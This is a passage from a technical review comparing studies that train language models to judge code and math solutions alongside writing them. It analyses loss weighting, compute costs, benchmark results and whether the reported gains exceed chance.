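| A quarter of a written solution | 20% | 5.9% |
| Half | 20% | 11.1% |
| The same | 20% | 20% |
| Twice | 20% | 33.3% |

Ruan and colleagues report that, before training, Qwen3-4B used 13,732 tokens per solution on their training problems, but they give no figure for judgments. If judgments took about 3,400 tokens each, averaging per token would cut their weight from 20% to about 6%, a far bigger change than the 0.8 factor could make.

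The objective printed in their paper averages per response, so length doesn't affect the balance, but software doesn't always follow the printed formula. verl averages over all tokens by default, and its documentation warns that the original GRPO's per-response averaging may be unstable with long reasoning. It also cites research that blames the original GRPO for needlessly long responses, especially wrong ones. Averaging per response spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer over more tokens, so each token is discouraged less.

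V1-PairRL averages over tokens. Singh and colleagues write the objective with separate terms for writing and judging. If the software averages each term over its own tokens, $\lambda$ controls the balance regardless of output length, but if it pools the tokens from both, the task with longer outputs gets more weight.

With pooled tokens, the balance can also drift during training even if no one changes a setting. Singh and colleagues found that reasoning grew longer in all the models they trained. If the reasoning before a program grows faster than the reasoning before a verdict, the weight on judging falls.

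### Mixing the tasks or taking turns

Critique-Coder and V1-PairRL mix writing and judging tasks throughout training. A developer can instead alternate between blocks of each task, or train on one first and then the other.

*ExecVerify* (2026) first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about what happens when a program runs, a skill related to judging code but not the same. It then trained the model to write programs, with the fraction of tests passed as the reward.

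In a staged schedule, the two rewards never appear in the same batch, so they don't need to be weighted against each other. The balance depends on the length of each stage and on how much of the first skill the model retains after the second. Ending with code writing should also help keep the model from growing too used to giving assessments, which Ruan and colleagues suspect happened to their judgment-only model. However, the model may forget how to judge, and it gets no practice judging the mistakes it makes later. Researchers have compared staged, alternating and evenly mixed training mainly in mathematics.

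### What judging costs

The compute needed for judging depends mostly on how many extra outputs the model has to produce. If it writes $k$ solutions to each of $N$ problems and judges each solution $m$ times, the number of outputs rises from $Nk$ to $Nk(1+m)$, as Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *FABSVer*. Ordinary GRPO requires especially many outputs because it needs several verdicts on the same solution to compute an advantage. With eight solutions and eight verdicts on each, the model would produce 72 outputs per problem instead of 8.

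| Training method | Outputs per problem or item |
|---|---|
| Writing only | 8 |
| Writing, then one verdict on every program | 16 |
| Writing, then eight verdicts on every program | 72 |
| Critique-Coder | 8 programs or 8 verdicts |
| V1-PairRL | 4 programs and up to 4 judgments |
| FABSVer | 8, each with an answer and a verdict |

Critique-Coder avoids the extra outputs by having the model judge stored programs and by replacing some writing tasks with these judgment tasks. Each batch of 128 items produces 1,024 rollouts, whatever the mix of tasks. With 20% judgment tasks, about 205 of these are verdicts and 819 are programs. The model therefore gets a fifth less writing practice, and the software has fewer programs to run on tests. The method also requires producing and labelling the candidate solutions once.

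V1-PairRL gives up more practice at writing programs. Singh and colleagues allowed eight rollouts per problem. V1-PairRL used four for programs and four for judgments, while their comparison model, trained only on test rewards, used all eight for programs. V1-PairRL compares judgments across different pairs, so it doesn't need several verdicts on the same pair.

Writing four programs instead of eight also makes hard problems less useful. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a group of eight contains both successes and failures 57% of the time, but a group of four does so only 34% of the time. The model learns nothing about writing from the other groups. The difference is much smaller (99% and 88%) for a problem the model solves half the time.

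The number of judgments also varies. At a 10% success rate, there is a 66% chance that all four programs fail. V1-PairRL never pairs two wrong programs, so this leaves the model nothing to judge. Unless the software substitutes pairs from other problems, the model judges fewer pairs when it is weak and more as it improves.

Training runs with the same number of rollouts can use different amounts of computation. A judgment prompt in V1-PairRL contains the problem and two complete programs, and the response can be much shorter or longer than one that writes a program. A comparison based on total tokens or GPU-hours would be fairer. Singh and colleagues found that their comparison model did no better when it trained for longer with fewer rollouts, which makes it less likely that V1-PairRL's results come only from using smaller groups.

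### An answer and a verdict in one output

FABSVer removes the separate judgment task. In each response, the model reasons about a mathematics problem, gives an answer, checks it, and ends with a verdict on whether it is correct. If the response has the right format, its reward depends on both the answer and the verdict, as the table shows. The last two columns give the GRPO advantages in two invented groups of eight responses. The mixed group has two, one, three and two responses of the four types, in the order listed. In the other group, every answer is wrong, and the model correctly judges its answer to be wrong in two of the eight responses.

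| Answer | Verdict | Reward | Advantage in the mixed group | Advantage when all answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | +1.59 | – |
| Right | Wrong | 0.5 | +0.25 | – |
| Wrong | Right | 0.25 | −0.42 | +1.73 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −1.09 | −0.58 |

Pan and colleagues chose these values so that a right answer always earns more than a wrong one, and the mixed group works as they intended. But when all the answers are wrong, dividing by the standard deviation turns a reward of 0.25 into an advantage of +1.73. The update then reinforces the whole response, including the reasoning that led to the wrong answer, because the model correctly judged that answer to be wrong. Separate judgment tasks don't have this problem, because the update reinforces only the assessment.

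The reward also favors optimistic verdicts. Suppose the model thinks its answer is right with probability $p$. Saying "correct" earns $p$ on average, and saying "incorrect" earns $0.5p + 0.25(1-p)$. The first is larger whenever $p$ is above 1/3, so the model should approve some answers that it thinks are probably wrong. With an ordinary judgment reward, the threshold is 1/2. Pan and colleagues saw their models approve nearly everything early in training. They attribute this to the growing number of right answers, which raised the reward for approval without any improvement in judging. The models learned to recognize their errors later, when their answers were improving more slowly.

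FABSVer took 98, 136 and 244 GPU-hours to train models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. RISE, an earlier method that asks for the verdict in a separate prompt, took 192, 192 and 384. FABSVer therefore used 29 to 49% less GPU time, although the RISE figures appear to be approximate, since they are identical for the two smaller models.

The models also solved slightly more problems than models trained only on whether their answers were right. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 44.1%, compared with 41.7%. But FABSVer also periodically replaces the reference model that limits how far the policy can move. Without these replacements, the 7B model scored 42.6%, so combining the tasks accounts for at most 0.9 points of the 2.4-point gain. The comparison scores also come from an earlier paper rather than a matched run. The comparison is even less controlled at the smaller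 sizes, because those models first learned the format by imitating correct responses from the 7B model.

The verdicts improved far more, at least by measured accuracy. The 1.5B model judged 79.8% of its answers correctly, compared with 26.8% for the model trained only on answers. But most of its answers to the harder benchmarks were wrong, which makes them easy to judge. On the AIME contest, it solved 4.6% of the problems and gave the right verdict 91.7% of the time, while always answering "incorrect" would have been right 95.4% of the time. Giving the more common verdict on each of the five benchmarks would have averaged 76.1%, not far below FABSVer's 79.8%.

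Balancing the labels or selecting near misses would be hard in this design because each verdict is about the answer the model has just written. Pan and colleagues trained only on mathematics, so it isn't known whether the method would work for code, where a response would have to contain both a whole program and the check of it.

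## Experiments on whether judging code improves writing it

A direct test compares two copies of the same model, one trained only to write programs and the other also trained to judge them. Each copy then writes programs for new problems, with one attempt per problem and no help from a critic. Ruan and colleagues ran this test with Critique-Coder, and Singh and colleagues ran it with V1-PairRL. In both studies, the copy trained to judge solved more problems. However, most of the gains are only a few points, and several benchmarks have fewer than 300 problems, so luck could explain part of the improvement.

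### Critique-Coder

Ruan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both in the mode that reasons at length before answering. They trained two copies of each model on the same problems with the same settings. One copy received every problem as a writing task scored by tests. The other received a random fifth of the problems as judgment tasks instead, so it trained on a fifth fewer writing tasks. During evaluation, every model used the same sampling settings and could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

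| Model | Training | EvalPlus | BigCodeBench Full | BigCodeBench Hard | Aider-Polyglot | LiveCodeBench v5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 85.2 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| 4B | Test rewards | 84.9 | 40.6 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 56.6 | 45.7 |
| 4B | Test and judgment rewards | 86.5 | 43.1 | 23.0 | 24.4 | 59.0 | 47.2 |
| 8B | None | 85.8 | 44.6 | 23.6 | 28.4 | 57.5 | 48.0 |
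| 8B | Test rewards | 86.2 | 44.5 | 24.3 | 34.5 | 59.6 | 49.8 |
| 8B | Test and judgment rewards | 87.7 | 46.6 | 27.0 | 35.6 | 60.8 | 51.5 |

Ruan and colleagues state in their abstract that the mixture beats training on test rewards alone on every benchmark. In the table, it does so in nine of ten comparisons, and in the tenth the two trained 4B models tie at 23.0 on BigCodeBench-Hard.

The paper emphasizes gains over the untrained models, which include the effect of ordinary training on test rewards. For instance, the 8B model's score on Aider-Polyglot rose by 7.2 points, but test rewards alone raised it by 6.1. On average across the benchmarks, test rewards alone added 0.9 points for the 4B model and 1.8 for the 8B model. Replacing a fifth of the writing tasks with judgment tasks added another 1.5 and 1.7 points, respectively. If these averages are accurate, a small amount of judging improved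 scores about as much as all of the ordinary training.

Ruan and colleagues also compare their models with larger ones. They write that their 4B model beats DeepCoder-14B on every benchmark, but their table shows DeepCoder-14B ahead on LiveCodeBench, 60.6 to 59.0. These comparisons don't help to answer whether judging code improves writing it, because the larger models also differ in their data and training.

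### Logic questions and longer reasoning

The 4B models also answered questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Ruan and colleagues report results on four of its 23 tasks:

| Task | No training | Test rewards | Test and judgment rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Arithmetic (calculations with dates and times) | 40.5 | 45.0 | 48.5 |
| DisambiguationQA (what a pronoun refers to) | 43.3 | 43.3 | 47.5 |
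| Zebra Puzzles (working out who has what from clues) | 36.5 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| BoardgameQA (conclusions from conflicting rules) | 66.5 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| Average | 46.7 | 48.8 | 52.8 |

None of the training data contained such questions, so judging code seems to have improved something more general than coding. The scores are consistent with 120 questions for DisambiguationQA and 200 for each of the other tasks. If those counts are right, the model trained on the mixture answered 384 of the 720 questions correctly, and the model trained on test rewards answered 356. A gap of 28 questions is fairly large for a test of this length, but the result covers only one model size and a small selection of tasks. All four tasks also end in a short answer, as a judgment task does, so they resemble judging programs more than writing them.

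On LiveCodeBench, the model trained on the mixture reasoned for longer and put many more explanatory comments in its code than the one trained on test rewards. Ruan and colleagues take the longer reasoning as a sign of more reflection. They don't report what the extra reasoning contained, so it could include more checking, more attempts at a solution, or repetition.

Longer reasoning can raise the score without any change to the model's weights. In another experiment, Ruan and colleagues made the trained 4B model continue reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped. By default it used about 13,000 tokens per question and scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench. After four extensions it scored 62.0. This 3-point gain is larger than the 2.4-point gap between the two trained 4B models, so the difference in their reasoning length might explain the whole gap.

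### V1-PairRL

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 24,000 programming problems from the DeepCoder collection. Each run lasted 150 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. V1-PairRL used half of its rollouts for judging, so it wrote 38,400 programs, while the comparison model trained on test rewards alone wrote 76,800. Singh and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by pass@1 on the DeepCoder validation set.

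V1-PairRL had half as much practice writing code, but its pass@1 was higher on all three benchmarks, by 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench v5, 2.7 on LiveCodeBench v6 and 8.7 on CodeContests. The published version of the paper, by Singh and colleagues, extends the training to mathematics and to tasks without automatic checks, but the largest gain in pass@1 is still 8.7 points.

V1-PairRL may have scored higher partly because it reached the token limit less often than the model trained on test rewards alone, which reached it most often. All the trained models reasoned at greater length than before training, and many answers reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. When a model was still reasoning at that point, the software inserted an instruction to answer immediately and allowed another 2,000 tokens. The paper doesn't report how often each model reached the limit, so it's hard to estimate how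 much this affected the scores.

The two studies therefore differ on reasoning length. In Critique-Coder, the model that had practiced judging wrote longer reasoning than its comparison model, but in V1-PairRL, the comparison model seems to have written the longest reasoning.

#### Pairs compared with single programs

Singh and colleagues trained a third model, V1-PointRL, which judged one program at a time but was otherwise trained the same way, including the division of rollouts. According to the paper, V1-PairRL also wrote better code than this model, and the gap was largest on CodeContests, at about 6 points. This is difficult to check, because the caption of the chart the paper refers to describes a comparison with the model trained on test rewards alone.

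If the figure is right, V1-PointRL beat the model trained on test rewards by only about 3 points on CodeContests, and most of the 8.7-point gain came from judging programs in pairs. That would weaken the general claim that judging code improves writing it, since Critique-Coder's judgment tasks also show one program at a time.

V1-PairRL also differs from Critique-Coder in that it judges fresh programs instead of stored ones. In the comparison described earlier, Singh and colleagues measured an advantage for fresh programs of 5.2 points on LiveCodeBench v5, 4.2 on v6 and 6.1 on CodeContests. They measured this advantage only after each model had chosen among several of its own programs.

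### Could Critique-Coder's gains be luck?

Critique-Coder's headline result is on LiveCodeBench v5. Ruan and colleagues used the problems released between October 2024 and February 2025, but they don't state how many there were or how many answers they sampled for each. All six LiveCodeBench scores of their trained models, including two from the experiment on the share of judgment tasks, match a whole number of problems out of 166, which strongly suggests that they sampled one answer per problem. If so, the 4B model trained on the mixture solved 98 problems and the one trained on test rewards solved 94. The 8B models, in the same order, solved 101 and 99.

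The standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance, and a difference of less than about two standard errors is weak evidence. For a score of $p$ on $n$ problems, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 59.0% on 166 problems has a standard error of 3.8 points. The difference between two independent scores of about this size has a standard error of 5.4 points, more than twice the observed gap of 2.4 points.

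This calculation is too pessimistic, because both models attempted the same problems. An unusually hard set of problems would lower both scores and leave the gap much the same. A paired comparison takes this into account by looking only at the problems where the models disagree. Let $b$ be the number that only the first model solves and $c$ the number that only the second solves. The standard error of the gap is then

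$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The gap between the 4B models means that $b - c = 4$, but Ruan and colleagues don't report $b$ and $c$ separately. The table shows three possibilities. The last column gives the chance of a gap of at least four problems, in either direction, if each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model.

| Problems only the mixture solves | Problems only test rewards solve | Standard error of the gap | Chance of such a gap by luck |
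|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.2 points | 13% |
| 11 | 7 | 2.5 points | 48% |
| 22 | 18 | 3.8 points | 64% |

Even in the first row, the best possible case for Critique-Coder, luck would produce such a gap about one time in eight. For the 8B models, the gap is only two problems, and luck would produce it half the time even in the best case.

The second row is probably closer to the truth. Before training, Qwen3-4B had a pass@1 of 43.72% and a pass@2 of 49.05% on the training problems. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, then pass@2 is $1-(1-p)^2 = 2p - p^2$, so the difference between pass@2 and pass@1 is $p(1-p)$. Two attempts at the problem have different outcomes with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice that difference. This works out to an average of 10.7% across the training problems, or about 18 problems out of 166. The same model could therefore easily get scores four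 problems apart if it took the test twice. (LiveCodeBench problems may vary more or less than the training problems.)

#### The choice of checkpoint

Ruan and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench v5 to choose the best checkpoint from each run, which inflates the chosen checkpoints' scores. By the same estimate of variability, a single score on 166 problems varies by about three problems each time the model is tested. If a run had five equally good checkpoints, the highest of their five scores would be about three and a half problems (2.1 percentage points) too high on average.

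If both training runs had the same number of checkpoints, checkpoint selection should help them about equally, so it doesn't necessarily favor the mixture. But the 4B model trained on test rewards scores only 2.4 points higher than the untrained one, and selection alone could account for most of that difference.

#### Stronger evidence from BigCodeBench

The other benchmarks were not used to choose checkpoints. For each one, the next table gives the difference in score between the 4B model trained with the mixture and the one trained with test rewards alone, and two estimates of the standard error. The first estimate assumes the two models' scores are independent. The second assumes a paired comparison in which the models disagree on 10.7% of the problems, as two attempts by the same model would.

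| Benchmark | Problems | Gap, 4B | Gap, 8B | Standard error, unrelated | Standard error, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench Full | 1,140 | +2.5 | +2.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| EvalPlus | 542 | +1.6 | +1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 225 | +0.8 | +1.1 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 166 | +2.4 | +1.2 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| BigCodeBench Hard | 148 | 0.0 | +2.7 | 4.9 | 2.7 |

The estimated paired standard errors are probably somewhat low, because two differently trained models should disagree more often than two attempts by one model. Even so, the full BigCodeBench results are much better evidence than the headline result. With the mixture, the 4B model solved 28 more tasks than with test rewards alone, and the 8B model solved 24 more. Both gaps exceed two paired standard errors, while no gap on the other benchmarks is much larger than one.

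Part of the 4B gap on BigCodeBench exists because ordinary training lowered the model's score from 42.0 to 40.6. The mixture scored only 1.1 points higher than the untrained model. The judgment tasks may have prevented some damage from training on contest problems, which are quite different from BigCodeBench's tasks with software libraries. This explanation fits the 8B result less well, since ordinary training hardly changed that model's score and the mixture still raised it by 2 points.

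### Only one training run of each kind

The standard errors above only show whether two particular trained models differ, not whether the training method caused the difference. The order of the problems and the sampled rollouts vary from run to run, so two runs of the same method produce different models. Neither Ruan and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues report repeated runs.

This also limits how much the consistent results across benchmarks can prove. Nine of the ten gaps are positive, but all ten come from only two pairs of training runs, and a model from a lucky run would probably do better on most of the benchmarks. Even if the method made no difference, the mixture would come out ahead at both sizes about a quarter of the time.

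Cao and He give some idea of how much runs vary. For ExecuCritic, they repeated training on Qwen3-8B three times, and scores on each of five code benchmarks had a standard deviation between 0.5 and 0.9 points. The difference between two single runs would then vary by about 1 point. (Their confidence intervals for the gains look too narrow, however. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the interval extends only about two tasks on either side of the estimate.)

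Adding this to the paired estimate for BigCodeBench gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for each model size, and about 1 point for the average gap of 2.3 points across the two sizes. This is reasonable evidence that Critique-Coder's judgment tasks helped on BigCodeBench, but it depends on a variability estimate from a different training method. Cao and He trained small adapters, and results could vary more when training all of a model's weights.

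#### V1-PairRL's gains

Singh and colleagues sampled 16 programs per problem, so luck in individual answers matters much less. The main uncertainty within a benchmark comes from how much the gain varies between problems. If the changes in success rate have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across $n$ problems, the standard error of the average gain is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. They don't report $\sigma$, so the table uses two plausible values.

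| Benchmark | Problems | Gain | Standard error if σ is 20 points | Standard error if σ is 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 279 | +2.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 131 | +2.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| CodeContests | 165 | +8.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The gain on CodeContests is almost four standard errors, even with the larger standard error, and much larger than the variation between Cao and He's runs. It is therefore unlikely to be luck, unless V1-PairRL's training varies far more than theirs. The truncated answers are a more serious concern than luck. The gains on the two LiveCodeBench editions are less certain, but across their 410 problems combined, the average gain is 2.8 points, with a standard error between 1.0 and 1.5.

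It isn't clear why the gain on CodeContests is three times as large as the others. All three benchmarks consist of contest problems, so a general improvement in coding should have helped on each.

Singh and colleagues report that training the comparison model for longer didn't close the gap. A second run with a different random seed would have been useful, particularly for a result this large.

### Related tests on code

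Several other experiments from 2026 train models to check code as well as write it, but none repeats the two studies exactly. *ReVeal*, which appeared at ICLR 2026, trains a model to write and verify code over several turns using tools. Since checking is part of each attempt, a better final program could come from better writing or from catching more mistakes. ExecuCritic also improved results for a second model family, raising DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's average from 45.9% to 49.2%. The coder and the critic have separate weights, so this gain isn't evidence of transfer.

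CoVer, described earlier, comes closer to testing this directly. Its gain of about 2 points from learning to write tests is similar to most of the gains above.

Mohsin and colleagues used a larger model, with 30 billion parameters. As counts, the scores given earlier are 107 of 270 issues fixed with a reward only for correct patches, 110 with an added reward for tests that detect wrong patches, and 116 with credit assigned to individual assertions.

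The step from 107 to 110 issues most closely resembles adding a judgment reward, because both score a whole assessment at once. That gain of three issues could easily be due to chance. The full gain of nine is more substantial but still uncertain. If the two models disagreed on a tenth of the issues, the standard error would be about five issues.

The benefit also depended on which wrong patches were used to evaluate the tests. When Mohsin and colleagues removed the deliberately broken variants from the full method, the resulting model fixed 103 issues, four fewer than the model rewarded only for correct patches. A poorly designed checking reward may therefore be worse than none, although the difference is too small to be sure.

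The paper also tests whether learning to write code improves judging it. Each model wrote tests to judge the same set of correct and incorrect patches. Before reinforcement learning, the model's tests rejected 73% of the incorrect patches and accepted 72% of the correct ones. Training that rewarded the model only for writing correct patches raised these figures to 78% and 74%, while the full method raised them to 87.4% and 80%. Learning to write patches therefore produced about a third of the improvement in judging them.

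## Evidence from mathematics, where judging is trained alone or first

In Critique-Coder and V1-PairRL, the model practices judging and writing in the same run, so it is hard to tell what judging contributes by itself. Researchers working on mathematics have separated the two by training models only to judge solutions, or to judge first and solve later, and then measuring how well the models solve problems. Labels are also easier to produce in mathematics, because a script only has to compare a final answer with the correct one.

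### Imitating critiques

The idea goes back to *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), which used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Each of its 50,000 training examples contained a problem, a solution that might be wrong, and GPT-4o's critique of the solution. The model learned to reproduce the critique. At test time it received only a problem and answered it without writing a critique.

The next table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce solutions. Every version started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained on problems from the WebInstruct collection. The average covers six mathematics benchmarks.

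| What the model imitated | MATH | Minerva-Math | OlympiadBench | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The collection's own solutions | 59.0 | 13.2 | 19.9 | 35.1 |
| Verified solutions only | 62.0 | 12.5 | 22.1 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's solutions | 73.2 | 25.7 | 37.6 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 80.2 | 42.3 | 41.6 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o's critiques, short ones only | 78.4 | 40.4 | 40.1 | 55.2 |

The fairest comparison is between training on GPT-4o's critiques and training on its solutions, since the teacher is the same in both cases. Training on critiques scores 6.7 points higher, or 4.8 points higher when the critiques are about as long as the solutions. Much of the advantage comes from Minerva-Math, where the gap is 16.6 points.

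The training worked even with flawed critiques. The researchers found errors in roughly 20% of the 50 critiques they inspected, such as missed mistakes or complaints about correct steps. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, the average was still 52.0. Whether the criticized solutions came from the collection or from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself also made little difference (57.1 and 55.1).

Training took 8 GPU-hours, and the resulting model matched one trained by reinforcement learning with about 140 times as much computation. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) went further in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, training models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on critiques of many solutions to a single problem. The models still improved on a range of reasoning tasks. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so the critiques presumably helped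 the models use abilities they already had.

Training on both critiques and solutions gave worse results than training on critiques alone, which averaged 57.1. The researchers took another 50,000 examples from AceMath, a set of high-quality solutions. Training on these alone gave an average of 49.7, mixing them with the critiques gave 54.8, and training on the critiques first and the solutions second gave 51.6. In that last case, training on the solutions seems to have undone most of the gain from the critiques.

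This is only indirect evidence about judgment rewards, because GPT-4o's critiques often explain how to solve the problem correctly. A model that imitates them is therefore also trained to solve problems, whereas a judgment reward depends only on whether the model's verdict was right.

### Rewarding nothing but verdicts

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters without a teacher, using GRPO and rewarding only correct verdicts on the model's own solutions. For comparison, they trained copies of the same models only to solve problems. Both kinds of run used the same 17,000 problems and lasted 1,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt.

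In each step of the judging run, the model first wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems. A script marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, then selected 128 solutions, half of them correct, from a wide range of problems. The model wrote eight verdicts on each selected solution, and the update used only these verdicts. A judging step produced 2,048 outputs in total, twice as many as a solving step.

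The models then tried problems from six benchmarks, making 16 attempts at each problem. The table gives average accuracy and average response length.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

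Models trained without any reward for solving problems did about as well as models trained only to solve them, and gave responses that were 24 to 74% shorter.

The averages hide some large differences, especially for the 7B model:

| Benchmark | 3B, trained to solve | 3B, trained to judge | 7B, trained to solve | 7B, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
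| OlympiadBench | 27.4 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| Minerva | 17.0 | 17.1 | 25.3 | 25.2 |
| AMC23 | 50.9 | 46.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| AIME24 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
| AIME25 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 18.1 | 11.7 |

The 1.5B model did better on all six benchmarks when trained to judge. The larger models did worse on AMC23 and AIME25, and the 7B model lost more than a third of its accuracy on AIME25, possibly because these contest problems need long reasoning. The 7B model used 6,397 tokens per AIME25 problem when trained to solve and only 1,369 when trained to judge. But its responses to AIME24 were just as short, and it did better on that contest. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so the loss on AIME25 and the gain on AIME24 could both be mostly luck. The gains on MATH500, which has 500 problems, are more reliable.

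#### How strong was the comparison?

Matching a model trained to solve problems is impressive only if that training worked well. Chen and colleagues' results table doesn't include the untrained models, but Pan and colleagues list scores from another study for the same three models. On MATH500, the untrained models scored 37.5, 61.0 and 73.8. After 1,000 steps of training to solve problems, they scored 53.7, 59.6 and 70.9, so the two larger models may have gained nothing on this benchmark.

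The two studies sampled responses at different temperatures (a setting for how random the choice of tokens is), and their Minerva scores are too far apart for the evaluations to be equivalent. Still, on MATH500, judging practice seems to have beaten a rather weak result from solving practice. Solving practice appears to have helped a lot on AMC23, where the untrained 7B model scored 50.6 and solving practice beat judging practice by 5.6 points.

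#### Noticing errors partway through

Chen and colleagues think that training a model to judge makes it better at noticing its own mistakes while it is still working on a problem. To test this, they collected the untrained 7B model's reasoning on 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 turn it into unfinished solutions that contained mistakes, and had each model continue from there. The model trained to judge reached the right answer considerably more often than the other two. The model trained to solve problems did only marginally better than the untrained model.

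This is good evidence that the model can recover from an error someone else planted. It doesn't establish that the same ability produced the benchmark results, because a model's own errors may be harder for it to detect.

### Whether practice at solving improves judging

Chen and colleagues also measured the opposite effect. All the models judged the same solutions, written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows how often their verdicts were right.

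| Model | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

For the two smaller models, learning to solve didn't bring a corresponding improvement in judging, as the paper concludes. But the 7B model's judging improved almost as much from solving practice (4.4 points) as from judging practice (5.0 points). The 7B result is closer to what Mohsin and colleagues found for code, where learning to write patches produced about a third of the total improvement in judging them.

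Experiments with RISE, the slower method that preceded FABSVer, further support the conclusion. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models on about 8,500 mathematics problems. Each step used PPO to update the model on 1,024 problems to solve and 128 tasks judging its own fresh solutions. The next table uses the five-benchmark averages that Pan and colleagues reproduce.

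| Model | Solving, trained to solve | Judging own answers, trained to solve | Solving, RISE | Judging own answers, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0 | 26.8 | 24.4 | 74.5 |
| 3B | 32.5 | 35.8 | 33.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 41.7 | 46.6 | 42.9 | 69.2 |

For the models trained only to solve, average judging accuracy is 3 to 5 points above average solving accuracy, and the two are within 10 points of each other on every benchmark. A model that approves nearly all of its own answers would score roughly this way, since its verdict is right exactly when its answer is right. Training on solving apparently left these models with little ability to recognize their own wrong answers.

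RISE greatly improved judging by this measure, but the averages overstate its skill, as they did for FABSVer. Always giving the more common verdict on each benchmark would have scored 77.4, 72.2 and 69.4 for the three sizes, about the same as RISE. The results on MATH are more convincing, because the 1.5B model solved only 54.6% of the problems but judged 75.9% of its answers correctly.

Training on judgment improved solving by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, even though RISE added its judgment tasks to a full set of solving tasks and so had an eighth more rollouts per step.

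### Staged, alternating and mixed training

Chen and colleagues then compared three ways of combining the two skills. The staged version spent 400 steps on judging and then 600 on solving. The alternating version switched to judging after every few solving steps, using the solutions from those steps. The mixed version trained on both in every step, as RISE does. Each run again lasted 1,000 steps.

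| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Judging only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Mixed | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Judging, then solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Alternating beat solving alone at every size, by an average of 1.6 points. At 7B, it also avoided the large loss on AIME25 seen with judging alone. Alternating scored 17.7 on that test, compared with 11.7 for judging alone and 18.1 for solving alone. The mixed version scored 9.8 on AIME25 and had the lowest average of all.

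Many of the other differences are too small to interpret. The six benchmarks count equally in the average, and three of them have only 30 or 40 problems. If a training method's effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across problems, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1 point. The paper reports no repeated runs. So the advantage of alternating over solving alone is moderately well supported, but the results can't be used to rank the remaining methods reliably.

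The staged version, however, did no better than judging alone. After 400 steps of judging, 600 steps of solving problems brought the models to about the same accuracy as 600 more steps of judging.

### Judging first on a larger model

Duo and colleagues trained a model in stages and got a very different result. They started with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned it on worked examples of long reasoning. Their method, JudgeRLVR, then trained it to judge stored solutions for 145 steps and to solve problems for the next 105. A comparison model trained on solving for all 250 steps, more than twice as many.

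They also trained one model on the judging stage alone, and another on an equal mixture of judging and solving tasks in place of that stage. The second model then went through the usual solving stage.

| Benchmark | Before training | Solving only | Judging only | Judging, then solving | Mixture, then solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| AIME25 | 74.1 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
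| MATH500 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 69.0 |
| BeyondAIME | 55.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 63.9 | 63.4 |
| Average | 74.0 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| Average length, in tokens | 22,600 | 23,400 | 22,400 | 14,800 | 16,400 |

Judging alone and solving alone each raised the average by about 2 points. Judging followed by solving raised it by almost 6, with most of the gain on the two hardest benchmarks, HMMT and BeyondAIME. The mixed run partly replicates this result, because it also included judging before the final solving stage and reached nearly the same scores, so the improvement is less likely to have come from one lucky run.

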